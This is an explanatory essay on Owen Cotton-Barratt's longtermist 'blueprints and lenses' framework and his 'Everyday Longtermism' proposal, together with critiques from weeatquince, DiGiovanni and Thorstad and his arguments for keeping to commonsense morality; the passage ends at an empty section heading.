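# Owen Cotton-Barratt on longtermist decision-making: "Blueprints and lenses" and "Everyday longtermism"

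## Choosing rules when distant effects are hard to foresee: blueprints and lenses

Owen Cotton-Barratt is a researcher who worked at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute in 2020. He wrote for the online forum of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to try to find ways to do the most good. In *How to think about an uncertain future*, the pseudonymous forum writer weeatquince (2020) traces the movement to Oxford academics who compared charities for the world's poorest people in the mid-2000s. Some members later turned to the long-term future.

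Cotton-Barratt (2020), in *Blueprints (& lenses) for longtermist decision-making*, prefers to define longtermism as the view that the very long-term effects of actions "should be a significant part of our decisions about what to do today". But nobody can foresee most of those effects. A chat that delays a friend by five minutes may change whom the friend meets and marries, and so who is alive centuries later. People therefore cannot tell whether the long-run effects of an action are good or bad overall, a problem philosophers call cluelessness. The philosopher Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, examines the resulting objection that distant effects may be so hard to predict that near-term ones mostly determine the expected value of an action (the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities), however much the far future matters.

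### Blueprints

Cotton-Barratt's post of 21 December 2020 is about what people who want to act on longtermist grounds should do for now. In practice, they will use rules of thumb simple enough for a person to apply in a reasonable time. Cotton-Barratt would rather they discussed those rules openly than worked them out alone, and he proposes some vocabulary for the discussion.

A *blueprint* is a set of principles for choosing actions, meant for people with limited time and knowledge, which aims at good longtermist behaviour when they follow it. Blueprints differ in how hard they are to describe and in how good they would be to follow. The post has a mixed list of them, not all of which Cotton-Barratt likes:

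- Form accurate views about the future, then take the actions that look best according to those views.
- Maximise donations to a set of charities that someone has vetted as good uses of money.
- Improve decision-making across society, especially in places with leverage over other places.
- Be helpful to people, and try to end up working near things that might matter.
- Follow any of the others, but only in ways that commonsense morality regards as good.

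The list also includes Cotton-Barratt's own implicit blueprint, the principles he actually uses, which he says he may not know how to write down.

Most blueprints combine a proxy goal with a heuristic that doesn't refer to effects. A *proxy goal* is a nearer, more visible aim that a person pursues because it should serve the long-term future. Cotton-Barratt's example is "intellectual progress made on AI alignment by 2040", alignment being the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. In 2040 people can judge, at least roughly, whether the progress happened, but anyone who adopts the goal has to take it partly on trust that such progress helps the far future. (Better decision-making is another proxy goal, and Cotton-Barratt later built a proposal on it.) One heuristic of the second kind is "be considerate", which a person can apply without forecasting the results.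 Whoever chooses that rule still needs a reason to think that considerate people tend to leave the future better off, so they have to consider distant effects when choosing the rule rather than each time they act.

### Lenses

Even when people cannot tell which actions are good for the distant future, Cotton-Barratt thinks choosing good rules is easier "in some ways", mostly because people can put more effort into it. The best blueprint probably varies less from person to person than the best action does, so a community can spend far more time on a blueprint than anyone could spend on a single decision, with more people examining it from several angles.

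These are good reasons if people lack time to think, but weaker ones if they lack information, because a thousand people who pool their thoughts about the year 3000 still have no observations from it.

A *lens* is a perspective that gives partial, noisy information about how good a blueprint is. Cotton-Barratt offers six.

Applying the **timeless lens** means asking whether the blueprint would have been good 50, 150 or 500 years ago, and whether it would stay good if almost all of society tried to follow it. The **optimistic lens** involves imagining someone who does a really good job within the blueprint's advice, and asking how good the result seems. The **pessimistic lens** involves imagining someone who technically follows the advice but performs badly or makes errors of judgement. The **simplification lens** involves imagining someone who rounds the blueprint off to a cruder version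 and follows that.

The last two lenses involve particular aims. With the **maxipok lens**, one asks whether the blueprint would reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. "Maxipok" is short for maximising the probability of an OK outcome, a rule of thumb from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. With the **passing-the-buck lens**, one asks whether the blueprint would leave people in the future with better motivation, resources and knowledge to act for the good of the long run.

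Cotton-Barratt recommends using many lenses rather than picking the best one, because each gives a noisy reading. The blueprints that deserve most confidence are those that look good under many lenses at once. Such a blueprint is *robust*, meaning that it is still good when the goal, the world or the person's competence differs somewhat from what was assumed. Of the six lenses, the timeless lens varies the world, the optimistic, pessimistic and simplification lenses vary the person and their grasp of the advice, and the other two vary the goal.

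People who plan for governments reason in a similar way. In *A practical guide to long-term planning*, weeatquince (2021) calls a decision robust if it is unlikely to fail across different fields and ways of thinking, and recommends using many decision tools and trusting a conclusion more when they converge on it. But a plan that is good enough in every scenario may not be the best in any of them, and the same could be true of a blueprint that passes all six lenses.

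The pessimistic and simplification lenses are useful because blueprints get passed on to people who may misapply or simplify them. The first blueprint on the list, for example, is to form accurate views and act on them. Few alternatives would serve an excellent forecaster better, but an overconfident follower will commit just as fully to a bad forecast, and after a few retellings the advice may have shrunk to "do what you think is best". The inventor of a blueprint will miss both problems if they imagine only a competent, fully briefed follower, as they most naturally would.

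### Two blueprints under six lenses

Cotton-Barratt says the post "is laying out a framework, and not applying it". The comparison below is therefore an illustration, not his view. It compares "maximise donations to vetted charities" with "improve decision-making across society", first without the constraint of commonsense morality and then with it.

| Lens | Maximise donations | Improve decision-making | What the constraint changes |
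|---|---|---|---|
| Timeless | Mixed. In 1520 or 1870 the rule was as good as the vetting of the day. If nearly everyone followed it, money would outrun the charities' capacity to use it. | Fairly good. Better courts, records and science would have helped in most periods, though also in the hands of conquerors. | Helps if everyone follows the rule. Helps less in 1520, when common morality tolerated religious persecution. |
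| Optimistic | Good, up to a ceiling that the list of charities sets. | Very good. A skilled person can look for the places where improvement matters most. | A small cost, since it closes some options that a skilled person could have used well. |
| Pessimistic | Usually a small failure (little money raised), occasionally a bad one (misled donors, harmful work done for the salary). | Worse. People may mistake their own opinions for better decisions and install them where they have most leverage. | A large gain for donations. A smaller gain for decision-making, because honest and considerate people can still be wrong. |
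| Simplification | "Raise as much money as possible." The vetting has gone. | "Help people think clearly", which is harmless, or "get clever people into power", which may not be. | Depends on whether the constraint survives the retelling. |
| Maxipok | Good if the charities work on existential risk, otherwise weak. | Plausibly good, but indirect. Dangerous projects also benefit from competent decisions. | Little direct change. |
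| Passing the buck | Passes on resources if the charities build something lasting. | Strong on knowledge. Does little to make later people care about the far future. | Some gain, if later people inherit more trust. |

Decision-making does better under the timeless, optimistic and passing-the-buck lenses, and donations do better under the pessimistic one. The ranking reverses because leverage multiplies the effects of good and bad followers alike. Almost every entry for donations depends on the word "vetted". The donor's rule is easy to follow only because someone else has already answered the hard question, so the blueprint cannot be more reliable than that person.

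The constraint helps most under the pessimistic lens, mostly by guarding against dishonesty. (Cotton-Barratt gives fuller reasons for relying on ordinary morality in a later essay.) Under the simplification lens its value is uncertain, because it depends on what people drop when they retell the blueprint. Someone who hears only the constraint, without the ambitious goal, will still be considerate and do little harm, but the constraint is no help if it is dropped first. So a blueprint's author has some reason to put the constraint at the front, where people are less likely to lose it.

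### Who chooses the lenses?

Someone who distrusts the choice of blueprint can also distrust the choice of lens, and then the method used to choose lenses. Cotton-Barratt raises this regress himself and replies that "it seems like it's getting a bit easier as we step up meta ...". He thinks he can more or less recognise a reasonable lens, and guesses that others who have spent a while on the question would judge much as he does. He does not consider the method for choosing lenses a big enough part of the problem to need a name.

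Agreement among people who have spent a while thinking about longtermism is a reasonable practical reason to stop. Every method of deciding stops somewhere, and people who disagree about donations might well agree that a plan should still work when someone follows it carelessly. But their agreement is weak evidence that the lenses are sound, because they have often read the same authors and could have picked up their views from the reading.

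Cotton-Barratt also concedes that the distinction between blueprints and lenses is not sharp. The maxipok and passing-the-buck lenses look like checks on how well a blueprint would achieve a particular proxy goal, and "reduce existential risk" could itself serve as a blueprint. One can also combine lenses, for instance by asking whether a blueprint would have reduced existential risk at various points in the past. Cotton-Barratt suggests that someone might work out a clearer set of concepts.

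The blur between blueprints and lenses causes a problem in the table. Improving decision-making scores well under the passing-the-buck lens partly because that lens already counts better-informed successors as a success. This is close to judging the blueprint by its own goal, so that score should carry less weight than the blueprint's good score under the timeless lens.

### When all the lenses share a blind spot

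The case for trusting agreement among lenses depends on where their errors come from. In a simple model, each lens yields the blueprint's true value plus two errors, one independent of the other lenses' errors and one shared by all the lenses. If the independent error has variance *p* and the shared error has variance *s*, the average of *n* lenses has an error variance of *s* + *p*/*n*. With *p* = 6 and *s* = 3, a single lens has an error variance of 9. Using six lenses reduces it to 4, but adding more can't bring it below 3. Comparing the lenses' readings can't reveal the shared error either, because it shifts them all by the same amount.

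There is some reason to expect the optimistic, pessimistic and simplification lenses to share a large error, because each ends with the same present-day person judging how good the result would *seem*.

An argument from 2025 suggests that the shared error may be very large indeed. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, calls the problem *unawareness*. People picture some possible outcomes too coarsely to evaluate them, and other outcomes have never occurred to them at all. In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that ordinary expected-value reasoning is therefore a poor fit for anyone who wants to weigh all consequences impartially. A later summary, DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, breaks the argument into three premises:

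1. To justify preferring action A to action B on impartial grounds, it is not enough that A looks good by some heuristic. One needs grounds to expect that an idealised version of oneself, able to add up all the possible consequences, would rank A higher.
2. If one's understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, one has no such grounds, and the two actions are incomparable.
3. For consequences across the whole future, human understanding is that coarse.

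Impartial concern for consequences therefore doesn't justify preferring any action over any other. DiGiovanni represents the value of a strategy as a range of numbers, one for each reasonable way of filling in the missing detail, and ranks one strategy above another only if it does better on all of them. If strategy A's advantage over strategy B runs from −3 to +5, neither ranks above the other, and using the midpoint to call A better by 1 would be arbitrary.

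Several of Cotton-Barratt's lenses look vulnerable to this. Someone using the timeless lens treats success in 1870 as evidence about the far future, but DiGiovanni replies that whatever made a strategy work on a small, familiar scale may mislead on an unfamiliar one. He also doubts attempts to steer away from irreversible bad outcomes, which is the aim of the maxipok lens, because people can neither control their influence on such events precisely enough nor compare the outcomes finely enough. He has much the same doubts about leaving the problem to better-equipped successors. These lenses could all favour the same blueprint and all be wrong because of one consideration that nobody has thought of.

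One reply came from weeatquince, who in September 2020 had called cluelessness a non-problem that results from using expected-value calculations where they do not belong and disappears once people decide by other means. DiGiovanni rejects this in his first premise, which holds that anyone who uses a heuristic for the sake of the far future must still explain why it tracks the far future. Another reply, which DiGiovanni credits to Lewis, is that human guesses are at least slightly better than chance, as the record of geopolitical forecasting suggests, and that this is enough to act on. DiGiovanni considers the forecasting record weak evidence. He also argues that people are biased in which possibilities they think of, perhaps towards the interesting ones, and he sees no principled way to weigh these biases against the record. In *Announcing*, Tremlett and Aldred (2026) launched an essay competition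 on the argument, with up to $50,000 for an exceptional answer, and wrote that no definitive critique had appeared.

The disagreement with Cotton-Barratt is about whether the lenses' readings correlate, even faintly, with how the whole future goes. He needs them to, but the 2020 post's only argument for this is the sense that judgement gets easier at higher levels. The framework is much better supported over the decades people can partly foresee, where careless followers and garbled advice do recognisable damage. DiGiovanni holds that norms such as honesty and compassion can still guide people who are clueless about total consequences, so a clueless person could keep the moral constraint, though no longer for longtermist reasons.

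### Thirty years or fifty

Cotton-Barratt ended the post by inviting readers to describe their own blueprints. On 28 December 2020 weeatquince, who works on policy, proposed aiming to leave the world, thirty years from now, in the best possible state to face whatever comes next. (This is nearly the same as the passing-the-buck lens, but with a fixed date, so it is another case where the distinction between blueprints and lenses blurs.) The thirty-year horizon came from practice, since almost no business, government or policy-maker plans more than 25 to 30 years ahead. The idea of starting from a clear long-term vision also came from practice, and weeatquince cited work in Wales and Portugal.

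Cotton-Barratt liked the blueprint but said he more often thinks about 50 years. Suppose AI development brings critical junctures in 40 years, meaning moments that could turn out in more than one way and that affect the course of the future. He can still imagine a route from the present to that point, in which students now choosing careers become professors and the people they teach build the critical technology. At 60 years, the chain feels too tenuous to him. For policy in particular, he more or less agreed that a shorter horizon seems right.

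The thirty-year figure is how far ahead institutions set targets, and the fifty-year figure is how far ahead one person can trace a plausible chain of influence through other people's careers, so each could be right for its own purpose.

The same forum account also published two essays on planning, one before this exchange and one after. *How to think about an uncertain future* came out on 5 September 2020, more than three months before Cotton-Barratt's post, and the practical guide followed on 10 October 2021. A note added to the first essay directs readers to the second as an updated version. Neither essay gives the author's full name, but the philosopher Toby Ord calls the author Sam in a comment on the second.

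In the guide, weeatquince gives more support for the thirty-year figure. Long-term plans usually start from a vision with no date, then set broad targets 10 to 30 years ahead and more detailed ones for the next few years. The guide argues that politicians' lack of incentive to look further doesn't explain this limit, because plans concentrate on the next few decades even in forestry and climate policy, where the incentives are better. Forestry England, for example, mostly plans ten years at a time, with an occasional brief look 30 or 50 years ahead. But some of the guide's other examples cover longer periods. Britain's climate target for 2050 dates from an Act of 2008, and the plan for flood risk on the Thames estuary runs to 2100, with provision for changing it along the way. The thirty-year horizon therefore seems to be more a sensible convention than a limit on what people can foresee.

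weeatquince's comment of December 2020 also held a complaint, which Cotton-Barratt's answer passed over. Hardly anyone in the longtermist community, it ran, needs blueprints and lenses at present. They might help research staff who are deciding what to study, or someone in policy, but "most folk are not making any such decisions", and the community seemed badly cut off from real choices about how to improve the world. Ord's comment on the 2021 guide gives a partial defence. Longtermists, he wrote, mainly use their concern for the future to pick which problems to work on, and much of the benefit comes at that step, before any long-range planning starts. Donors and students do face that choice. They face it rarely, though, and a blueprint that helps only then has nothing to offer on an ordinary working day.

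## Everyday longtermism: better decisions as a goal for ordinary life

In early 2021 Cotton-Barratt published "Everyday Longtermism", an essay on what longtermism implies people should do when they vote, teach, manage a team or have friends to dinner. He wanted a blueprint for such situations rather than the single best action in each, which would depend heavily on the circumstances and might be strange or hard to find.

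### Three reasons to want guidance

Strong longtermism, as Cotton-Barratt describes it, is the view that people should make all decisions according to their long-term effects. For a great many decisions, nobody knows what that means. The view also seems to recommend discarding ordinary moral intuitions, since those intuitions don't rest on long-term effects. Cotton-Barratt worries that this could leave a gap unless longtermists find new grounds for the intuitions or something to replace them.

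Another reason is that, in Cotton-Barratt's view, an ethical outlook spreads more easily if its followers have many chances to practise it and to notice whether others do, because they then come to see themselves as people who live by it. The practice should be more than a token activity. It should resemble the high-stakes decisions longtermists care about most, so that getting better at small decisions also makes people better at large ones. People who encounter an idea as broad as longtermism also naturally ask what it means for their daily lives, and what the world would look like if everyone accepted it. Cotton-Barratt thought longtermism could plausibly have millions or tens of millions of supporters within a few decades, and the movement could then run short of useful advice to give them.

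He calls his last reason more speculative. If many altruists are looking for the best ways to help, they will find the large, good opportunities and use them up. Small opportunities aren't worth the effort of a search, so some very good ones may remain.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that large projects produce 5 units of good per hour of work, and that a one-hour opportunity worth 50 units would take 100 hours to find. Nobody should go looking for it, because those 100 hours would produce 500 units if spent on large projects. But someone who is already in the right meeting can get ten times the usual return on that hour if they notice the chance, and a rule of thumb could help them notice. If recognising such a chance takes a minute's thought, and one situation in a hundred contains one, then checking all hundred uses time that would otherwise produce about 8 units, while taking the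 one chance produces 45 units more than an hour of the usual work.

All of this depends on the "one in a hundred" figure, and Cotton-Barratt says it is an open question how the opportunities are distributed and how efficiently altruists find even the large ones. The example also assumes that a person can tell a 50 from a 0 in a minute, which is difficult when most of the value lies decades away. Cotton-Barratt thinks all three reasons are weaker if the decisive moments for the future come soon.

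### Why decision-making?

Cotton-Barratt gives four criteria for a proxy goal that people can use in everyday life. Ideally, it would:

- be good, in expectation, for the long-term future;
- be broad enough that many decisions have some bearing on it;
- be robust to small changes in the goal or the world;
- fit with the goals that suit larger, more strategic decisions.

Cotton-Barratt feels best about improving decision-making as a goal. He doesn't know how to quantify it, but he would give more weight to bigger improvements, to more important decision-makers, and to spreading the idea that good decision-making matters. The far future is mostly too distant for people to see what they should do about it, so he thinks their main task is to leave the world with people and organisations that are well placed to choose, meaning that they aim for good things and are competent at achieving them.

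The goal is broad, since nearly everyone works with, votes for or advises somebody who makes decisions. It also applies to strategic work. For example, once people can foresee a global catastrophe, trying to prevent it is a good decision. His definition nearly guarantees that the goal is good for the future, because it would be odd if more decisions that aim at good things and achieve them made the future worse. It is harder to tell whether the things people do in the name of better decision-making actually lead to better decisions.

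One commenter on the essay doubted this. Voters who choose politicians for their character may elect people who only seem reliable instead of those with the best policies, and people who learn a few decision-making skills may become overconfident. The commenter suggested that narrower goals, such as abolishing factory farming or promoting anti-racism, are safer proxies because they "incorporate their own ends". Closing half the factory farms would still spare many animals, but someone who only partly learns a decision technique might do worse than if they had never learned it.

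The commenter is probably right about careless followers. But choosing the right goal matters much more when the goal is narrow. Someone in 1600 who wanted a narrow moral goal might well have chosen the suppression of heresy, and even partial success would have done serious harm. Narrow goals also have no bearing on most meetings and votes. They suit people who are confident about which ends will matter, and longtermists who worry about cluelessness usually lack that confidence.

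### Five people who might have donated instead

The essay has five imaginary examples of people pursuing the goal:

- **Alice** votes for a candidate whose character she trusts, despite disagreeing with some of the candidate's policies, and encourages others to do the same. This makes it a little more likely that principled people hold power, and gives politicians a reason to be principled.
- **Bob** teaches in a primary school, where he helps children to see themselves as moral actors and rewards clear thinking.
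- **Clara** manages a team in the tech industry. She encourages them to do things properly and for the right reasons rather than chase short-term results, and speaks about this at conferences.
- **Diya** is a science journalist who tries to give readers a clear picture of what people do and don't understand about how the future might go.
- **Elmo** hosts dinner parties. He is curious about his guests' views on the coming decades, pushes back warmly on what doesn't make sense to him, and occasionally explains why he cares about the long term.

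A second commenter liked the essay but worried that acts like these would distract people from better ones. They take time and energy. They could also dilute longtermism's image, so that it attracts fewer of the people who might have done something more ambitious. Or people might feel that they had done their share and stop there. (The commenter vaguely recalled evidence of this from climate change, but not whether it was more than a single study.)

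They were mainly thinking of donating as the better act. They thought that in a world with 5 million longtermists, a fairly typical teacher would do more good by donating more, and more effectively, than by trying to influence how pupils think about morality. They had been a teacher, and expected it to be really hard to change pupils' moral thinking in a lasting way.

Cotton-Barratt gave two replies, which he admitted were somewhat in tension. First, he said that any guide to everyday situations has to cover activities that aren't the most valuable thing a person could be doing. Effective altruists swap tips on batching their grocery shopping, for example, though nobody thinks groceries are the most important place to be efficient. The commenter answered that efficient shopping has a more direct benefit, because it frees up time and money for important work. Second, Cotton-Barratt wasn't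 sure the examples were much worse than the alternatives. He later estimated, for each activity, the total yearly spending by longtermists at which it would do about as much good as donating for the same effort.

Donors tend to fund the best projects first, so an extra dollar does less good as total spending rises. A *low* figure means the activity is strong, because it matches donating even when total spending is still low. The last column of the table follows another commenter in assuming that people in developed countries earn about $30,000 a year and could give a tenth of it.

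| Example | Yearly longtermist spending at which it rivals donating | Number of people giving $3,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Clara (manager) | $1–10 billion | 0.3–3 million |
| Diya (journalist) | $10–100 billion | 3–33 million |
| Alice (voter) and Bob (teacher) | $100 billion–$1 trillion | 33–330 million |
| Elmo (dinner host) | No figure. He comes close to recruiting longtermists, so his efforts lose value as spending grows, much as donations do. | – |

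Cotton-Barratt called these numbers "super crude" and said he might well disagree with them if he tried again. At face value, they support the objection about teachers. Five million people giving $3,000 each would provide $15 billion a year, far below the $100 billion at which Bob starts to compete with donating. At $15 billion, Clara would already do more good than she would by donating, and Diya would do about as much. Alice and Bob would match donating only if longtermism had tens of millions of generous donors. Cotton-Barratt's gut feeling was that his examples become competitive when the movement is about that size.

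The estimates leave out the practice in longtermist judgement that people get from these activities. Mainly for that reason, Cotton-Barratt would rather see the activities as a complement to donation than just a competitor. People can often do both. Elmo will eat dinner with somebody whether or not he donates, and Alice's vote takes an hour. The commenter agreed that they had partly misread the essay, which is about what anyone can do in everyday situations, perhaps alongside more effective actions. The comparison with donation matters more if Bob hasn't yet chosen a career, because teaching would take up most of the hours he could spend earning money to donate.

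### Norms that spread and correct themselves

How much Bob achieves depends on whether his pupils pass anything on. In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt offers a model of why good decision-making might spread by itself. He warns that he has been "playing around with" this model and has not compared it closely with the evidence.

Cotton-Barratt thinks that good altruistic decision-making is a *deep basin of attraction*, meaning that people whose beliefs are close to it tend to move towards it, and people who reach it tend to stay. He acknowledges that the metaphor is loose, because each person's beliefs depend so much on other people's.

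Many belief systems tell their followers to spread them. Sometimes this instruction is an arbitrary addition, which later followers could drop. But an altruist with enough self-awareness can derive it from their other beliefs. They want to help others and see that good altruistic decisions do help, so they want more people to make them. The instruction is hard to lose because anyone who holds the other beliefs can derive it again.

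The same altruist will notice that helping people depends on having true beliefs about what helps, so they keep looking for mistakes, including in the ideas they have been spreading. Cotton-Barratt compares this with science, where people have the tools and the cultural encouragement to discard false ideas. If he is right, the ideas should improve as they spread instead of drifting. He concludes that altruism, truth-seeking and self-awareness belong together, and that people shouldn't drop one for convenience. He is therefore optimistic about the ideas around effective altruism, though not necessarily under that name or with its current beliefs.

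A reader pointed out that the major religions are attractors too. They often motivate their followers to spread them in other ways, and they have been far more successful than truth-seeking altruism, which has also existed for millennia. Cotton-Barratt replied that truth-seeking altruism had particular strengths as an attractor, but that he was not claiming it was the strongest. He added that many people already have altruistic preferences, so nobody has to win them over to a totally arbitrary goal.

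Another reader questioned the comparison with science, arguing that scientific norms succeed largely because their usefulness is immediately visible (even a child can make a baking-soda volcano), and still take hold mainly among people with scientific training. Truth-seeking altruism would presumably need heavy investment in training too. Cotton-Barratt agreed that visible usefulness helps science, but said he had meant science as an example of norms that correct themselves, not norms that attract people. By "self-propagating" he meant only that people who have learned the norms go on to teach others.

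These replies are reasonable, but everyday longtermism still lacks much of the feedback that lets scientists correct their beliefs when experiments go wrong. Alice will find out within a few years if her trustworthy candidate is incompetent, and can then change how she votes. But nobody who votes for character now will ever know if doing so causes harm in 2150. Self-correction therefore works best on near-term effects, which are not longtermists' main concern.

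### How far does longtermism reach into daily life?

In *The scope of longtermism*, a paper accepted by the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that longtermism applies to far fewer decisions than many of its supporters think. He cites Cotton-Barratt's essay as a particularly broad version of longtermism, in which even what people talk about at dinner should promote goals that track far-future value.

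Thorstad calls an option *swamping* if its expected long-term benefits exceed the expected short-term effects of any option, including options nobody has thought of. The claim he criticizes holds for a decision if the best option is swamping and is also near-best for the long-term future. He gives three reasons why such decisions are rare.

The first is **rapid diminution**, where the probability of a long-term effect drops quickly as its size grows. Suppose an action's long-term effects follow a normal curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of ten lives saved. The chance of saving more than fifty lives is then less than one in a million, and astronomically large effects are so improbable that they add almost nothing to the expected value.

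Thorstad's evidence comes from research on which historical changes last. American forces bombed parts of Japan and Vietnam very heavily, but half a century later, economists found no statistically significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least affected areas. Hiroshima and Nagasaki were back to their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Thorstad's point is that much of the expected economic and demographic damage did not last. He doesn't claim that the bombing had no important long-term effects, since it ended a major war.

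**Washing out** is the tendency of possible good and bad effects to cancel. A driver might crash into the future founder of a world government, or into her chief opponent. People have little evidence about effects centuries away, and a mixed record even at 20 to 30 years, so Thorstad thinks they should stay close to a starting assumption that is symmetric between good and bad. He uses a formula from the economists Gabaix and Laibson to show how this works. Someone whose starting estimate is zero, and who then receives a noisy forecast, should multiply the forecast by

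D = 1 / (1 + variance of the noise / variance of the starting estimate).

If the noise has nine times the variance of the starting estimate, D is 0.1, and a forecast of +100 shrinks to +10.

**Option unawareness** means that people consider only a few of the options they have. Among millions of possible ways to spend $5,000 on preventing childhood blindness, there may be one (treating seventeen particular children on particular days, say) that would greatly improve the course of history, but a real donor chooses between half a dozen charities. Cotton-Barratt hopes that rules of thumb will help people spot good opportunities. This would partly address the problem, but no rule of thumb would lead a donor to those seventeen children.

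Thorstad accepts that some decisions may escape all three problems. His example is the Space Guard Survey, in which American astronomers have mapped about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, at a cost of $70 million. Extinction is permanent, astronomers forecast well, and Congress knew that the option existed. When Mathers (2025) asked the effective altruism forum *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, one person replied that the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill had already answered this paper with their argument for donating to asteroid groups. But that argument is close to the case Thorstad grants, so it does little to show that a dinner host's decisions escape the problems too.

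In the first version of the paper, *The scope of longtermism* (2021), Thorstad used childhood blindness as his main example of a decision with all three problems. The accepted version uses existential risk instead. He argues that preventing one catastrophe achieves less than it seems to if the risks are high, because another is likely to follow, and that it is hard to find a catastrophe to prevent if the risks are low. Attempts can also backfire. Effective altruists put at least $30 million into the AI company OpenAI, hoping to make the industry more careful, and Thorstad suggests they may have helped fund a developer of dangerous systems.

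This affects everyday life because anyone can buy a cheaper breakfast and donate the savings. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) explain that if work on existential risk were 10 to 15 orders of magnitude better than the best near-term charity, even a tiny effect on its funding could outweigh everything else about breakfast. If it is only one or two orders better, ordinary near-term considerations may matter more. They also describe a "many levers" argument, which neither of them firmly endorses, that nearly every choice slightly affects something that matters for the far future, such as economic growth, education or norms of civility.

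Cotton-Barratt's premise is weaker than the claim Thorstad attacks. When a reader asked what was specifically longtermist about the essay, Cotton-Barratt said he was relying on the idea that indirect effects over 50 years or more are "a bigger deal in expectation than the directly observable effects". This doesn't require an astronomically large future. For a dinner party, the indirect effects may not even need to be large, because the directly observable effect is only a pleasant evening.

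The bombing studies are still a problem for him, because they cover almost exactly the fifty years he mentions. If an effect shrinks by the same percentage every year and everything in the first fifty years counts as observable, the later effects outweigh the earlier ones only when the rate is below about 1.4% a year, a half-life of more than fifty years. At 5% a year, only 8% of the total comes after year fifty. Hiroshima's population recovered much faster than that.

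But bombs mainly destroy people and buildings, and everyday longtermism is mostly about norms. Some of the longer-lasting effects Thorstad lists do involve norms. The slave trade may have lowered social trust in the hardest-hit parts of Africa, and the introduction of the plough may have increased the gendered division of labour. He cautions that such findings are few, that many are disputed, and that most of the causes also had enormous short-term effects. Greaves and Tarsney are very uncertain about deliberate attempts to improve values or institutions. People have been pulling these in competing directions for thousands of years and, unlike with extinction, there is no clear mechanism to make an improvement last.

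A dinner party is a tiny cause by comparison, so its effect on norms could last only by spreading. If each person who picks up a habit from Elmo passes it on to 0.9 others on average, the chain reaches about ten people in total and dies out. If the average is one or more, the expected reach has no fixed limit. Cotton-Barratt's premise therefore depends quite heavily on the idea of a deep basin, at least for the smaller examples. One commenter suggested testing it by studying how moral habits spread through networks of friends, as researchers have done with happiness.

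Some of the five activities may be worthwhile even if the premise is false. A teacher who rewards clear thinking, for example, helps the children in the class. Thorstad also leaves open the possibility that what is best in the short term is often nearly best in the long term. But Cotton-Barratt says that for someone who thinks the indirect effects are very small, the best everyday actions might be saving money, or fundraising for charities they have strong reason to believe are effective.

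## Ordinary moral rules as a guard against confident mistakes

Cotton-Barratt's everyday blueprint recommends that people work towards better decision-making while following commonsense morality, which includes not misleading people, trying to be reliable and being considerate. Without these rules, the goal would let Alice spread a false rumour about the candidate she distrusts, since a lie that keeps a bad decision-maker out of office may well improve decisions. Cotton-Barratt gives three arguments for following the rules, and they differ a lot in strength.

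### What old rules have been through

Cotton-Barratt labels his first argument speculative. Commonsense morality seems to have come from a kind of selection that favoured rules producing good outcomes for a society when its members applied them locally. Longtermists would like a similar set of rules, selected for the good of a much larger future society. Ideally, they would let people act in many different ways, observe which actions turned out well in the long term, and encourage more of those, though nobody can actually do this. Cotton-Barratt expects that the resulting rules would overlap a good deal with the ones people already have, because present and future societies both benefit from fair decisions and suffer from selfishness and corruption.

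The argument depends on how large the overlap is. As an invented example, suppose every rule has one score for its effect on the society that uses it and another for its effect on the far future, and that both scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.6. A rule two standard deviations better than average for its own society is then, on average, 1.2 standard deviations better for the future. If the correlation were zero, a rule's past success would not help predict its effect on the future, and if it were negative, a well-tested rule would on average be worse for the future than a randomly chosen rule.

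The correlation is plausibly high for honesty and reliability. It is probably much lower for rules about things that past societies never faced. The norm that scientists should publish their results has served people well, but a biologist who followed it without exception would also publish instructions for making a dangerous virus. Selection also removes a bad rule only when the people it harms change it or lose out to others, and people born in 2300 can't do either for today's rules. A society may even have prospered by plundering its neighbours. So the argument supports ordinary rules about how to treat colleagues and voters much more strongly than ordinary attitudes to new technology.

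Cotton-Barratt doesn't expect commonsense morality to be exactly right. He is interested in working out which pieces people can "gently put down" and which new ideas they should add, but he would start from the existing rules and consider deviations slowly and carefully. Going slowly makes sense when dropping an old rule but is riskier when adding a missing one, since the technology that makes the new rule necessary may arrive first.

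### Why virtue should come before strategy

The second argument concerns naive utilitarianism, in which people pursue the outcome they calculate to be best and overlook indirect harms. Cotton-Barratt thinks utilitarianism has a bad reputation largely because its naive followers can do real damage when it is easy to lose sight of how an action causes harm. Commonsense morality helps prevent this. Someone who refuses to lie avoids the harm a lie would do, even if they never worked out how the lie would cause it.

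Cotton-Barratt plots how strategic a person is and how virtuous they are on separate axes, whereas people sometimes picture effective altruism and everyday morality as opposite ends of a line. Strategic people look for work with a lot of leverage, which makes their effects bigger, whether good or bad. In the table below, which uses invented numbers, strategy raises a person's leverage from 1 to 100.

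| | Not strategic | Strategic |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | +1 | +100 |
| Not virtuous | −1 | −100 |

Anyone who moves from the bottom left to the top right ends up at +100, but they pass through +1 if they become virtuous first and −100 if they become strategic first. Suppose 100 people set out and half stop after one step. If they all start with virtue, the total is 50 × 100 + 50 × 1 = 5,050. If they all start with strategy, the total is zero, because the harm done by those who stop halfway cancels out the good done by the others.

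Cotton-Barratt concludes that longtermists should spread something close to commonsense morality as part of their message. This adds little complexity, because people already know roughly what commonsense morality is. But he also thinks society lacks strategic thinking much more than it lacks pressure to be good. This matters because, in the table, someone who is already virtuous gains 99 by becoming strategic and nothing from more encouragement to be honest.

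Real people are more mixed than those in the table. If a person acts well with probability *p*, and bad acts do as much harm as good acts do good, more leverage helps whenever *p* is above one half. If bad acts do ten times as much harm, perhaps because one fraud destroys trust that took decades to build, *p* must be above 10/11, or about 91%. Most people don't know their own reliability that precisely, so they have reason to keep to the rules even when they feel sure an exception would be best.

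One commenter on the essay had similarly concluded that making people more intelligent can do harm if they are not benevolent enough, partly because they then carry out their harmful plans more effectively. Another commenter said they try to do very well by standard ethics and add a more debatable personal agenda on top. For example, they wouldn't steal money to give to the best charities, or skip an important family event to save time for charity work.

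### A signal that costs honest people less

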